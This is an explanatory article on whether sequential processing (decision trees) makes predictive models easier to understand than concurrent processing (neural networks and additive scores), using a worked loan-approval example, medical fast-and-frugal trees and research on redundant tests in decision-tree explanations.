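# Sequential and concurrent information processing and the interpretability of predictive models

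## What does it mean for a model to process information sequentially or concurrently?

A predictive model is a procedure that takes in facts about a case and returns a prediction. A bank might use one to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. Most predictive models now come from machine learning, in which a computer adjusts the procedure until it fits a large collection of past cases. Each fact the model takes in, such as an applicant's income, is an *input feature*.

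In *sequential processing*, a predictive model checks one feature at a time, and the result of each check determines which feature it checks next and which it ignores. In *concurrent processing*, a model combines many or all features in the same step. Decision trees are the usual example of sequential processing, and neural networks are the usual example of concurrent processing.

This distinction is relevant to interpretability. The chapter *Interpretability* in Christoph Molnar's textbook gives two informal definitions of the term: the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and the degree to which a person can consistently predict a model's result. Sokol and Vogt (2023) argued in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* that the way a model handles its inputs affects how understandable it appears to people. Their argument is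 easiest to examine on a model small enough to check by hand.

### One loan rule, three models

Suppose a bank records whether each applicant has a past default (P), a stable income (I) and outstanding debt (D), with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The bank approves the loan if the applicant has no past default and has a stable income, no debt, or both.

A decision tree expresses this rule as a branching series of tests. The first test, at the *root*, is on P, and a past default leads straight to refusal. If there is no past default, the tree tests I, and a stable income leads to approval. If there is no stable income either, the tree tests D, and debt leads to refusal and no debt to approval. The endpoints, which hold the predictions, are called *leaves*, and the tests that apply to an applicant between root and leaf form that applicant's *path*. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) formally define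 decision trees for yes/no features in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. In their definition, every test concerns one feature and has one exit for each value, and no path tests the same feature twice. Every applicant therefore follows exactly one path.

The same rule can also be written as a sum. The bank gives the applicant one point for a stable income, subtracts one for debt and two for a past default, and approves the loan if the total, I − D − 2P, is 0 or more. An *additive model* outputs a sum of separate contributions, one for each input feature. Here the bank also applies a cut-off at zero to turn the total into a decision.

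| P | I | D | Tests on the path | Tree | I − D − 2P | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | P, I, D | approve | 0 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | P, I, D | refuse | −1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | P, I | approve | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | P, I | approve | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | P | refuse | −2 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | P | refuse | −3 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | P | refuse | −1 | refuse |
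| 1 | 1 | 1 | P | refuse | −2 | refuse |

The tree and the score agree on all eight possible applicants, so nobody who saw only the decisions could tell which model the bank was using. The tree needs one test for four of the applicants, two tests for two of them and three tests for the remaining two, an average of 1.75 if all eight are equally common, whereas the score always uses all three features.

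The example also contains an *interaction*, a case where the effect of one input feature on the output depends on the value of another. A stable income turns a rejection into an approval only for applicants who have debt and no past default. But it always adds exactly one point to the score, so the interaction arises only when the bank compares the total with zero.

A neural network consists of *units*, each of which turns many incoming numbers into one number (or, in networks for images, into a map of numbers with one entry for each position in the picture). A typical unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the total through a simple function such as max(0, z), which replaces negative totals with zero. Units that the network computes together form a *layer*. Barceló and colleagues write the calculation for layer i as

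h⁽ⁱ⁾ = f⁽ⁱ⁾(h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾W⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾)

where h⁽⁰⁾ is the list of input features, W holds the weights, b holds the constants and f is the simple function. Each layer takes in the result of the layer before it.

By this definition, the loan score is already a neural network with a single unit. The unit has weights of −2, 1 and −1 for P, I and D, a constant of zero, and a final function that returns "approve" for any total of zero or more. A slightly more typical network would have a layer between the inputs and the final unit. One unit in that layer could compute max(0, D − I), which is 1 only for an applicant with debt and no stable income, and another could compute max(0, P), which is 1 only for an applicant with a past default. The final unit then approves the loan if both results are zero. This network also agrees with the tree on all eight applicants.

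The textbook chapter *Supervised Machine Learning* points out that multilayer networks and decision trees can each represent any function of discrete features, although a function that a simple network can represent may not have a simple tree. For discrete features, any difference in interpretability must therefore come from the form and size of the computation rather than from which functions trees and networks can compute.

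### Sokol and Vogt's claim

Sokol and Vogt discuss "ante-hoc" interpretability, the idea that people can understand a model from its own structure, without a second model that explains it afterwards. They name two broad types of information processing, sequential and concurrent, and add that concurrent processing varies in the "operational independence of processing with respect to pieces of information or collections thereof". Their example of sequential processing is a decision tree, which filters information and puts it in context step by step until what remains is brief enough for a person to follow. They describe a neural network as concurrent, and hold that concurrency keeps observers from seeing how the inputs turn into predictions. But because a network's layers form a hierarchy and operate independently, they say researchers can still get a glimpse of how it works, for instance by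 visualising the patterns that individual filters have learned.

Sokol and Vogt make the whole argument in one five-sentence paragraph of a position paper for a 2023 workshop on interpretable machine learning in healthcare. They ran no experiment. They cite two earlier studies of image networks to support the glimpse, but nothing to support the contrast between trees and networks, so that contrast is best treated as a hypothesis.

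They also don't define *operational independence* beyond the phrase above. It can be read as the degree to which a part of a model works, and can be understood, without reference to the other parts. They introduce the term to describe pieces of information, which fits the loan score, since the point for a stable income stays the same whatever the applicant owes. But they then apply it to the layers of a neural network, which are not independent in the same way because each layer's input is the output of the layer before. A researcher can record what a single filter responds to without tracing the rest of the network, but this shows that the filter can be inspected independently more than that it operates independently.

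Information processing is one of five conditions in Sokol and Vogt's framework. Another condition on the model itself is that its components, including the data and features, should be intelligible to the intended audience. The other three concern explanation. The first is whether a person can read part of the model without the rest. The second is whether the explanation comes from the model itself, or from a separate model or a different representation of the data. The third is whether a person, an algorithm or some mixture of the two does the reasoning needed to understand a transparent structure. Sokol and Vogt decline to recommend particular settings for any of these because they think the right combination depends on the audience and the use.

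The other conditions limit what the claim about processing can mean. Sokol and Vogt do not hold that sequential processing is enough to make a model interpretable. They say that a decision tree is interpretable only while it is small, and that a large one may need further treatment, such as extracting short rules. They also do not hold that every concurrent model is opaque. They list additive models among those that can stay interpretable at any size, "with certain caveats", and these are an awkward case for the claim because they combine all their features at once.

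### What a person should be able to do with the model

Sokol and Vogt draw on three senses of model transparency that Lipton (2016) distinguished in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Lipton complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant.

*Simulatability* concerns the model as a whole. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. The loan tree and the loan score are both easily simulatable. Lipton observed that the number of nodes in a tree may grow much faster than the length of a path. A full tree with ten tests on every path contains 1,023 tests, so a person could follow one applicant through it in a minute without grasping the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggested that simulatability may come in two versions, one based on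 the model's size and one based on the calculations needed for a single prediction. Size is also why Lipton refused to call trees or linear models intrinsically interpretable, since a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

*Decomposability* means that each input, parameter and calculation in a model has an intuitive explanation. A node in a medical decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and the −2 in the loan score can be read as a penalty for a past default. Lipton warned against trusting such readings too much. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or immune deficiency.

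*Algorithmic transparency*, as Lipton uses the term, concerns the learning algorithm. Training a linear model can be proven to reach a unique solution, but Lipton could not point to a similar guarantee for deep learning. Algorithmic transparency in this sense has little to do with whether the trained model processes its inputs one at a time or all at once. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three headings, but it uses algorithmic transparency to mean that the mathematical route from input to output can be examined.

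Sokol and Vogt's claim has two parts. The part about trees mostly concerns simulatability, particularly the work involved in a single prediction, while the part about layers and filters concerns decomposability, so evidence for one part need not support the other.

A tree also appears to make clear what a prediction does *not* depend on. We can make this idea exact by defining a *sufficient reason* as a set of input feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. For an applicant with a past default, P = 1 is a sufficient reason for refusal. An applicant with no default, a stable income and no debt has two short sufficient reasons for approval: P = 0 with I = 1, and P = 0 with D = 0. The tree's path contains only the first, because the tree happens to test income before debt.

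Definitions of a sufficient reason differ on whether it must be minimal. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, require that dropping any value from it would break the guarantee. Barceló and colleagues do not, so under their definition the complete list of an applicant's features always qualifies. This looser definition is more convenient for decision trees because it makes every path a sufficient reason. However, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) showed in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that a path may include tests that the guarantee does not need.

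A model's sufficient reasons depend only on the rule it computes, so the loan score and the loan tree, which agree on every applicant, have the same ones. P = 1 guarantees refusal under the score too, because a default subtracts two points and the other features together can add at most one. Readers can find this guarantee on the tree's path but have to work it out from the score.

### Three meanings of "sequential"

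Calling a process sequential may mean that its steps happen in order, that it skips what has become irrelevant, or that one step depends on the result of another. A decision tree evaluated in the usual way does all three, so the meanings are easy to confuse.

Psychologists have had the same trouble with the long-standing question of whether the mind handles several items one after another or all at once. In *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011) report that serial and parallel models look like opposites but are remarkably hard to tell apart by experiment. They add that researchers have often confused the arrangement of the processes with other properties, such as the stopping rule, which determines when processing ends, and dependency, the influence of one process on another. Both of these properties have close counterparts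 in predictive models.

The order in which steps run is a poor way to distinguish trees from networks. A network's layers must run in sequence because each can start only after the previous one finishes, whereas a tree's tests can all run at the same time. *A Tensor Compiler for Unified Machine Learning Prediction Serving* (2020) describes Hummingbird, a program that converts trees and other models into the matrix operations that neural networks use. One of its methods evaluates every test in the tree at once, then selects the leaf.

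In the loan tree, for example, a test counts as 1 if the feature is absent and 0 if it is present. An applicant with a past default, a stable income and no debt therefore gets 0, 0 and 1 for P, I and D. Each leaf's score is the sum of the tests that must be 1 on the path to it, minus the sum of those that must be 0. Tests off the path have zero weight. The applicant belongs at the leaf whose score equals the number of tests that must be 1. For the leaf "refuse because of a past default", both are 0. The other three leaves require scores of 1, 2 and 3, but this applicant's scores are 0, −1 and 1. A final lookup returns "refuse".

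In the worst case, the computation needed to run a tree this way grows with the square of the number of nodes. Another of Hummingbird's methods, which follows the tree down from the root, gives the same predictions with computation that grows only in proportion to the number of nodes. *Editable XAI* (2026) converts a tree that a user has written into an exactly equivalent neural network, whose operations are as concurrent in time as those of any other network. The first layer has a pair of units for every test, one for each outcome, and further units combine the outcomes along each branch.

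When Hummingbird runs all the tests together, it no longer skips the income and debt tests for an applicant whose past default is enough to decide the case. Those tests still don't affect the prediction, because the weights linking them to the leaf are zero. A loan officer could therefore still explain the refusal by the past default alone. If trees are easier to follow because they leave things out, the likely reason is that each prediction depends on few features, however many the computer evaluates.

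Steps depend on earlier steps in different ways in trees and networks. In a tree, the answer to one test determines which test comes next and the context in which it applies. For example, debt matters only after earlier tests have shown that the applicant has no past default and no stable income. In a network, each layer passes numbers to the next, and the meaning of a later unit depends on the meaning of earlier ones. Nobody can interpret the final unit of the small loan network without knowing what max(0, D − I) represents. The contributions to the loan score do not depend on one another in either way.

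Networks may also be hard to understand because each layer depends on the one before it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin attributes the opacity of deep learning models to their being "highly recursive", which suggests a long chain of functions, each applied to the results of earlier ones. Sokol and Vogt instead point to the mixing of inputs within a step. A deep network has both the long chain and the mixing, and a small decision tree has neither, so comparing the two cannot show which of these makes networks hard to understand.

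## Why can a decision tree explain a prediction in a few steps?

The paths in a decision tree are short because of the way a computer builds it. A learning algorithm starts with a table of past cases and their outcomes, and looks for the question that best separates the outcomes. It divides the cases into groups by their answers, then repeats the search within each group. Most of these algorithms are *greedy*, meaning they pick the best question for the current group without checking whether a weaker one would lead to better questions later.

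### Growing the loan tree

To compare questions, the algorithm needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A common choice is *Gini impurity*:

G = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

where p₁ to pₖ are the shares of the group with each outcome. Impurity is 0 if every case in the group has the same outcome. With two outcomes it can be at most 0.5, when the group divides evenly between them.

Suppose the bank has records of 100 past borrowers, of whom 50 repaid and 50 did not, so the impurity is 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. Of the 40 borrowers with a past default, 2 repaid and 38 did not, which gives an impurity of 0.095. Of the 60 without one, 48 repaid and 12 did not, which gives 0.32. The algorithm weights each group by its size, so the average impurity after the split is 0.4 × 0.095 + 0.6 × 0.32 = 0.23. Splitting on past default lowers the impurity by 0.27, compared with 0.115 for income and 0.007 for debt,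 so the algorithm makes past default the root.

The algorithm then makes the same comparison within each part:

| Group | Repaid / did not | Impurity | Drop if split on income | Drop if split on debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 50 / 50 | 0.500 | 0.115 | 0.007 |
| Past default | 2 / 38 | 0.095 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| No past default | 48 / 12 | 0.320 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| No past default, stable income | 36 / 4 | 0.180 | – | 0.005 |
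| No past default, no stable income | 12 / 8 | 0.480 | – | 0.320 |

It also needs a rule for when to stop. The bank might set it to leave a group whole if no question lowers the impurity by at least 0.01. Under that rule, the borrowers with a past default form a leaf, and so do those with no default and a stable income. Only the last group in the table is split again, by the question about debt. Each leaf predicts the more common outcome among its own cases. The result is the loan tree, which tests past default, then income, then debt. Other stopping rules limit the number of tests on a path or require a minimum number of cases in each leaf.

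Debt barely helps predict repayment across all 100 borrowers, but it helps a lot among the 20 with no past default and no stable income. In that group, all ten borrowers without debt repaid, and eight of the ten with debt did not. Sokol and Vogt describe a tree as "filtering, compartmentalising and contextualising information", and the loan tree does all three fairly literally. The first test filters information by removing income and debt from consideration for anyone with a past default. The split compartmentalises it, because the algorithm chooses later questions for one group without using data from the other. The two earlier answers provide the context for the question about debt.

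### Path length and tree size

A decision tree with d yes/no tests on every path has 2ᵈ leaves and 2ᵈ − 1 tests in total. If d is ten, the tree has 1,024 leaves and 1,023 tests, but each prediction uses only ten of those tests, or just under 1%. Doubling the number of leaves to 2,048 adds one test to each path, so the explanation of a prediction is only one step longer.

This is the favourable case, because the tree is balanced. The other extreme is a chain, in which each test sends some cases to a leaf and the rest to the next test. A chain with 1,024 leaves also has 1,023 tests, and its longest path includes all of them. But if half the remaining cases leave the chain at each test, the average prediction takes fewer than two tests. The length of explanations in practice therefore depends on both the shape of the tree and which leaves the cases reach. Some tests on a path may also be redundant,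 so an explanation can be shorter than its path.

### Reading one region at a time

Each leaf covers a region of possible applicants, and the regions do not overlap. Someone who fixes the first four answers in the 1,024-leaf tree is left with 64 leaves and 63 tests. A reader who cares only about those applicants can ignore the other 960 leaves, because they cannot affect their predictions. Sokol and Vogt make this point about large trees and a similar one about linear models, where a reader can study a few features and ignore the rest.

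The parts of a tree correspond to groups of applicants, while those of a sum correspond to features. A bank that wants to know how its model treats people with no past default can read one branch of a tree. To see how income affects predictions for all applicants, it has to find every income test in a tree but can read a single term in a sum.

Separate regions also make faults easier to find. Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017), in *FFTrees*, imagine a doctor whose three-question tree for heart disease falls from 90% to 50% accuracy within a year. The doctor can check the decisions made at each question in turn. If accuracy at the first question has dropped from 85% to 40%, the hospital may be running that test badly, or its patients may have changed. If it has barely changed, the fault is at a later question. This check is harder with a weighted sum, because every weight affects every decision.

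Neighbouring regions provide another kind of explanation, the *counterfactual*, which is a change to the case that would have changed the prediction. Sokol and Vogt point out that any two adjacent leaves of a tree can supply one. For example, the loan tree refuses an applicant with no past default, no stable income and some debt. Changing the answer about income leads to an "approve" leaf, so the bank can tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been stable. Changing the answer about debt gives a second counterfactual. The loan officer finds these by going back along the path, reversing one answer at a time and following the new branch using the applicant's other details, so a path of ten tests has only ten answers to reverse.

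Reversing the result of one test does not always change the prediction. An applicant with a past default, no stable income and debt would be refused even without the default, because the other branch leads through the income and debt tests to another "refuse". A counterfactual may also be true of the model but no help to the applicant, since no one can undo a past default. Each counterfactual holds only for that applicant, with everything else unchanged.

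The loan score gives the same counterfactuals about as easily. The first applicant's total is −1, and either a stable income or no debt would add the missing point. Counterfactuals are therefore no reason to prefer a small tree to a small additive model. Both are better in this respect than a deep network, which has no short path to reverse or simple total to change, so finding a counterfactual usually takes a separate search.

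### How much a person can keep in mind

A short path saves effort, and people may be unable to cope with a much longer one. In support of this, Sokol and Vogt cite the finding that people can hold about seven objects, give or take two, in *working memory*, the temporary store for information in use. The number comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which distinguished bits of information from *chunks*, the meaningful units into which people group them. More recent estimates are lower. *The Magical Mystery Four*, a review article, puts the limit at 3 to 5 meaningful items for young adults, and the British Psychological Society's *The value of a simple theory of working memory* gives the same range in its account of a meeting in November 2024.

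A path of ten tests is too long by any of these estimates. A person can still follow it, because that requires only the current question, but the limit matters when they try to keep all ten conditions in mind as the reason for the decision. Chunking helps to some extent. A loan officer who often sees "no past default, no stable income" may come to think of it as a single type of applicant, and Sokol and Vogt likewise note that repeated exposure lets people form new chunks. Still, the memory research supports only keeping explanations short, and a short list of contributions to a score would do that as well as a short path.

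Counting items also leaves out the work of relating them. In *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998) proposed defining mental capacity by the complexity of the relations a person can process. Halford, the psychologist who led this work, told the University of Queensland (1998) that people can generally recognise relations between four variables "in parallel".

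Halford and three colleagues tested this limit in *How many variables can humans process?* (2005). They gave participants bar charts of interactions between variables and asked them to complete partial descriptions to match the charts. In a simple interaction, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and prefer them more strongly when the cake is carrot than when it is chocolate. A third variable would change the size of that difference, and so on. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and on five-way interactions the participants did no better than chance. The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), and one said of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

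Halford's team chose interactions because people have to consider all the variables together and cannot easily divide the problem into smaller ones. A decision tree divides the problem for them. When a loan officer reaches the question about debt, the earlier answers have already settled past default and income, so only debt is left to consider. This plausibly makes a tree easier to follow than a formula with the same interactions, but the evidence is indirect because none of the 30 participants used a tree. The study also gives no reason to expect people to struggle with an additive model, since they can read each variable's contribution without relating it to the others.

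### Fast-and-frugal trees in medicine

Psychologists who study decision-making have developed a tree with especially short paths, called a *fast-and-frugal tree*. Every question has at least one answer that leads straight to a decision, so a tree with n questions has n + 1 exits. The loan tree is an example, with three questions and four exits. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, add that such trees should have few features, commonly three. In their experiment, people learned, applied and recalled a fast-and-frugal tree more easily than two other formats that gave the same answers.

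Keller and colleagues also count the START procedure for mass-casualty incidents ("simple triage and rapid treatment") as a fast-and-frugal tree. Rescuers first check whether the victim can walk. They class anyone who can as not needing urgent help, and ask further questions only about the rest. The New York City Fire Department used START on the morning of the September 11 attacks. *METASTART* (2021), a meta-analysis, describes START as the most popular disaster triage system in the world but its accuracy as "not well-known".

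Stopping early is safe only if no feature further down the tree could outweigh the answer already given. Phillips and colleagues call procedures with this property *non-compensatory*. In a compensatory procedure such as regression, a strong value on one feature can make up for weak values on others, so the user has to look at nearly every feature.

The case of a 65-year-old woman who may have heart disease illustrates how a decision tree differs from a logistic regression. The tree first checks her heart scan, which is normal, and then her type of chest pain, which is atypical angina. After these two questions, it classes her as low-risk. The logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, uses four facts about her, including her resting blood pressure of 120. The sum is −2.76 + 0.02 × 120 + 1.24 = 0.88, and 1/(1 + e⁻⁰·⁸⁸) gives a 70.7% probability of heart disease. At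 a threshold of 50%, the regression classes her as high-risk. The tree is much easier to apply by hand, but the two models disagree about this patient, and the tree's simplicity doesn't show which is right.

Phillips and colleagues also compared accuracy on ten real datasets. They trained each type of model on half of the cases, tested it on the other half and repeated this 100 times per dataset. Their measure was *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on positive cases and the accuracy on negative ones:

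| Model | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fast-and-frugal trees | 0.83 |
| Standard decision trees | 0.80 |
| Logistic regression | 0.82 |
| Regularised logistic regression | 0.83 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.78 |
| Random forests | 0.83 |
| Support vector machines | 0.86 |

The fast-and-frugal trees used an average of 1.76 features per case and ignored 87% of the available information. The support vector machines' lead is smaller than it looks, because their software crashed on two datasets. On the remaining eight, the fast-and-frugal trees averaged 0.85. On the heart disease data, though, they scored 0.78, while both kinds of regression, naive Bayes, random forests and support vector machines scored 0.81 or 0.82.

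Such trees do badly when many features each carry a little information. Phillips and colleagues give the example of an outcome that depends equally on ten features, so that any one question gives little information about the outcome but the sum of all ten features gives a great deal. If the first few features matter far more than the rest, a tree can do well even though the true rule is a sum. A tree can therefore be both short and accurate only when a few features largely determine the outcome.

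Asking the questions in order can also save money. A doctor who follows the heart disease tree can put off the later medical tests until the earlier results call for them. At the prices in the dataset, Phillips and colleagues estimate an average cost of about $123 per patient, compared with about $300 for running every test. This saving depends on doing the tests in sequence, so there is no such saving when a computer already has all the results.

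The best-known medical example comes from a hospital in Michigan. As Raab and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The power of simplicity*, tell it, doctors there sent about 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit, although only about 25% of those patients had a problem that warranted it. Researchers first offered the doctors the Heart Disease Predictive Instrument, a chart of some 50 probabilities with a pocket calculator to run a logistic regression. Two researchers, Green and Mehr, later designed a tree with three questions:

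1. Does the electrocardiogram show a particular anomaly, a change in the ST segment? If so, the patient goes to the coronary care unit.
2. If not, is chest pain the main complaint? If it isn't, the patient goes to a regular bed.
3. If it is, does the patient have any of five other risk factors? One is enough for the coronary care unit.

Raab and Gigerenzer report that the tree missed fewer sick patients than either the instrument or the doctors, and had a lower false-alarm rate. *Heuristic decision making in medicine* reports the same ranking. The third question covers five facts, so the tree uses more information than its three steps suggest, but a doctor needs to find only one of them.

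The hospital's own trial tested the probability charts rather than the tree. *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?* (1997) reports that handing out the charts in alternate weeks made no difference to admissions. Admissions had already dropped sharply at least six months earlier, after a talk at which the doctors learned about the instrument. From then on, the trainee doctors matched the instrument's best accuracy whether or not they used it, possibly because they had learned which facts to attend to. If so, they improved by ignoring irrelevant facts, and needed neither a calculation nor a fixed order of questions.

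### Do people think in sequence?

Researchers dispute whether people think about one thing at a time, so a resemblance to human thought may not explain why trees are easy to follow. The idea that people judge and decide by processing objects one by one has been among the most influential in psychology. In *Toward a richer understanding of human cognition*, Millroth (2021) argues that some 50 years of research have shown such serial models to be a poor description of what people do, and calls for more work on concurrent processing. A similar dispute exists about attention. The textbook chapter *Cognitive Architectures* contrasts the theory of a single attentional spotlight with experiments by Zenon Pylyshyn in which people tracked several targets at once.

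Serial and parallel accounts are hard to tell apart by experiment, as Townsend, Yang and Burns showed, so Millroth's conclusion may not be final. But the case for trees should not rest on their resemblance to human thought. Phillips and colleagues say explicitly that their trees are tools for prediction and may or may not reflect how anyone reaches a decision. Halford's limit of about four variables applies to concurrent processing. A person who can relate three or four variables at once may not need a model that takes them one at a time, and might understand a question about two features together as well as two separate questions.

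Despite this objection, the narrower claim that a tree's prediction is easy to check still holds. A loan officer who wants to verify a refusal can work through the tree deliberately, and each step requires only one fact and one comparison. This is easy whether the officer would normally consider the facts one at a time or together. Someone who naturally weighs several facts together may still find the result hard to accept. The loan tree refuses an applicant with a past default without considering a stable income or a lack of debt, and an officer can follow that reasoning but think it unreasonable.

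## When does working in sequence make a model harder to understand?

The obvious way to explain a tree's decision, repeating every answer on the path to the leaf, can produce odd explanations. For example, the loan tree approves an applicant with no past default, no stable income and no debt after three tests, so the explanation includes the lack of a stable income. Yet with a stable income, the applicant would have been approved one test earlier. No past default (P = 0) and no debt (D = 0) are therefore enough for approval, and the income test is *redundant*, meaning that the other answers on the path guarantee the prediction.

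The tree's other three-test path has the same fault. It leads to refusal for an applicant with no past default, no stable income and some debt. Having debt and no stable income is enough for refusal, because the tree also refuses everyone with a past default. The path therefore includes the applicant's lack of a past default even though it didn't contribute to the refusal.

Testing debt before income does not remove the redundancy. An applicant with no default, some debt and a stable income then goes through three tests, and the debt test is redundant. No tree for this rule avoids redundancy. For an applicant with no default, a stable income and some debt, the only minimal reason for approval is P = 0 with I = 1. For an applicant with no default, no stable income and no debt, it is P = 0 with D = 0. A tree without redundancy would need a path for each of these pairs of conditions. This is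 impossible because an applicant with no default, a stable income and no debt would fit both paths, and a tree sends each applicant down exactly one path.

Izza and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The paths of a tree can never overlap, and a tree is free of redundancy only if every path is also a minimal reason for its prediction. They consider it extremely unlikely that a tree learned from real data will meet this condition.

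### A long path with a one-fact reason

A path can exceed the reason for a prediction by almost the full number of features. Suppose a bank refers an application to a specialist if it has at least one of m warning signs:

f(x₁, x₂, …, xₘ) = x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ … ∨ xₘ

where ∨ means "or". Izza and colleagues prove that any tree that computes this rule exactly has a path of m tests on which one feature is the whole reason. The proof builds the tree from the top:

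1. The tree has to test one of the signs first. If the sign is present, the application goes to the specialist and the branch ends in a leaf.
2. If the sign is absent, the tree still has to find out whether the application has at least one of the other m − 1 signs. This is the same problem with one feature fewer.
3. The same step repeats until only one sign is left. The tree must test that one too, because the decision now depends on it.

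The tree is a chain of tests, whatever the order of the signs. If an application's only warning sign is the last in the chain, its path records m − 1 absent signs before the present one, which alone guarantees the referral. With 20 signs, the path contains 20 test results, although one is enough to explain the referral. The proof assumes only that the tree never tests a feature whose value earlier tests have already determined, so a better learning algorithm cannot remove this redundancy from the explanation.

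This worst case may be rare. If each of 20 signs is present in half of all applications, independently of the others, only about one application in 524,000 reaches the last test. An application with no warning signs also goes through all 20 tests, but no test is redundant, because finding any one of the signs would have changed the decision.

### How common redundant tests are

To find out how often redundancy occurs in practice, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs, Interpretable AI and ITI. They also examined other people's published trees, including some from OSDT and GOSDT, programs that search for an optimal small tree instead of choosing one question at a time.

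| Trees | Paths with a redundant test | Share of possible inputs on those paths |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable AI (average) | 32.1% | 20.1% |
| ITI (average) | 46.9% | 37.7% |
| Four published OSDT and GOSDT trees | 55–75% | 37–48% |
| 24 examples from textbooks, surveys and papers | 11–80% | 2–75% |
| The loan tree | 50% | 25% |

One of the OSDT trees classifies positions in noughts and crosses. One of its paths tests five squares, although the marks in the top-right and bottom-right corners are enough to determine the prediction. The other three tests, 60% of the path, are redundant. This tree came from a method designed to produce interpretable models, so making trees small does not solve the problem.

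The share of inputs is usually lower than the share of paths, because redundancy tends to occur on long paths, which each cover few inputs. The last column counts every possible combination of feature values equally, so it does not show how many real applicants or patients would get an explanation with redundant conditions.

Deep trees produce the largest gaps between the number of tests on a path and the number of features needed to guarantee its prediction. In a tree for a thyroid dataset, one path has 40 tests, but five or six features are enough. Some of the tests reuse a feature, since a path can compare the same measurement with several thresholds.

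Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means having short explanations, people should not call decision trees interpretable. They did not test this on readers. For someone who only wants to check a prediction, a redundant test takes a few seconds to read and may be needed to reach the leaf. Redundant tests do harm when someone treats the whole path as the explanation.

The path through a decision tree can mislead readers about which answers determined the prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets*, analysed a published tree for diagnosing meningococcal disease, a severe form of meningitis, without invasive tests. One path leads to a positive diagnosis after five answers: the patient is over five years old, has no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin), has no stiff neck, is vomiting and is in "zone 0". But the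 tree gives a positive diagnosis to every patient over five in zone 0, whatever their symptoms. This looks like a fault in the model, and the full path hides it, because a doctor reading the path would probably assume that the symptoms contributed to the diagnosis.

### Removing redundant tests

A computer can remove the redundant tests from a path quickly. The method of Izza and colleagues goes through the features on the path one at a time. It lets each feature take any value and checks whether the prediction could then change. For the applicant with no past default, no stable income and no debt, it works as follows:

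1. Let P vary while I = 0 and D = 0. A past default leads to refusal, so P = 0 has to stay in the explanation.
2. Let I vary while P = 0 and D = 0. Both values lead to approval, so the method drops income and leaves it free to vary from now on.
3. Let D vary while P = 0. An applicant with debt and no stable income reaches a refusal, so D = 0 has to stay.

This leaves P = 0 and D = 0. For each check, the program walks down the tree from the root, taking every branch at features that are free to vary and only the branches that match the path at other features. If it reaches a leaf with a different prediction, it puts the feature back. Features that the path never tests are free from the start.

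The computation for one path grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes times the number of features. Training a tree with Interpretable AI took 70 seconds on average, and removing the redundancy took 0.06 seconds. The method guarantees that nothing more can be dropped from the explanation, though a different, shorter one may exist.

### Repeated subtrees

A tree may also have to repeat the same tests in several places. Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant has a salary and savings, or a guarantor and collateral. A tree for this rule can test for a salary first and then, if the applicant has one, for savings. Applicants with no salary, and those with a salary but no savings, still need a guarantor and collateral. These two groups are on different branches, so the tree contains the tests for a guarantor and collateral twice.

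Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, use this rule to show another kind of redundancy. An applicant with a salary, no savings, a guarantor and collateral goes through four tests, but the last two alone are enough for approval. Each pair of conditions added to the rule lengthens the longest path by two tests, but two facts are still a sufficient reason for approval.

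The number of copies grows much faster. If the tree takes the pairs in order, each new pair adds two tests at the top and requires two copies of the tree for all the other pairs. The number of tests for k pairs is therefore

T(k) = 2 + 2T(k − 1) = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2

The tree has 6 tests with two pairs and 62 with five. The five-pair rule fits in one sentence with five short alternatives, but to recover it from the tree, a reader would have to notice that dozens of the tests are copies of others.

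Removing redundant tests also removes many of these repetitions. Huang and Marques-Silva shorten every path in a tree, turn each shortened path into an if-then rule and delete the duplicates. In the example with two pairs, three paths lead to approval. Two of them shorten to the same rule, "if guarantor and collateral, approve", and the third becomes "if salary and savings, approve". These are the bank's two reasons for approving a loan. The four paths to refusal become four rules with two conditions each. In total, 7 paths with 21 conditions become 6 rules with 12.

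The rules no longer form a tree, because several can apply to the same applicant. All the rules that apply give the same prediction, because each shortened rule guarantees the prediction of the original tree, and the tree makes only one prediction per applicant. At least one rule always applies, because every applicant follows some path in the tree and so meets the shortened version of that path's conditions.

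On the meningitis tree, this procedure turned 13 paths with 75 conditions into 12 rules with 44. Huang and Marques-Silva also tried it on trees for 44 public datasets, where it removed about a quarter of the conditions. The average path lost 46% of its conditions in one tree but only 3% in several others. Every conversion took less than two seconds.

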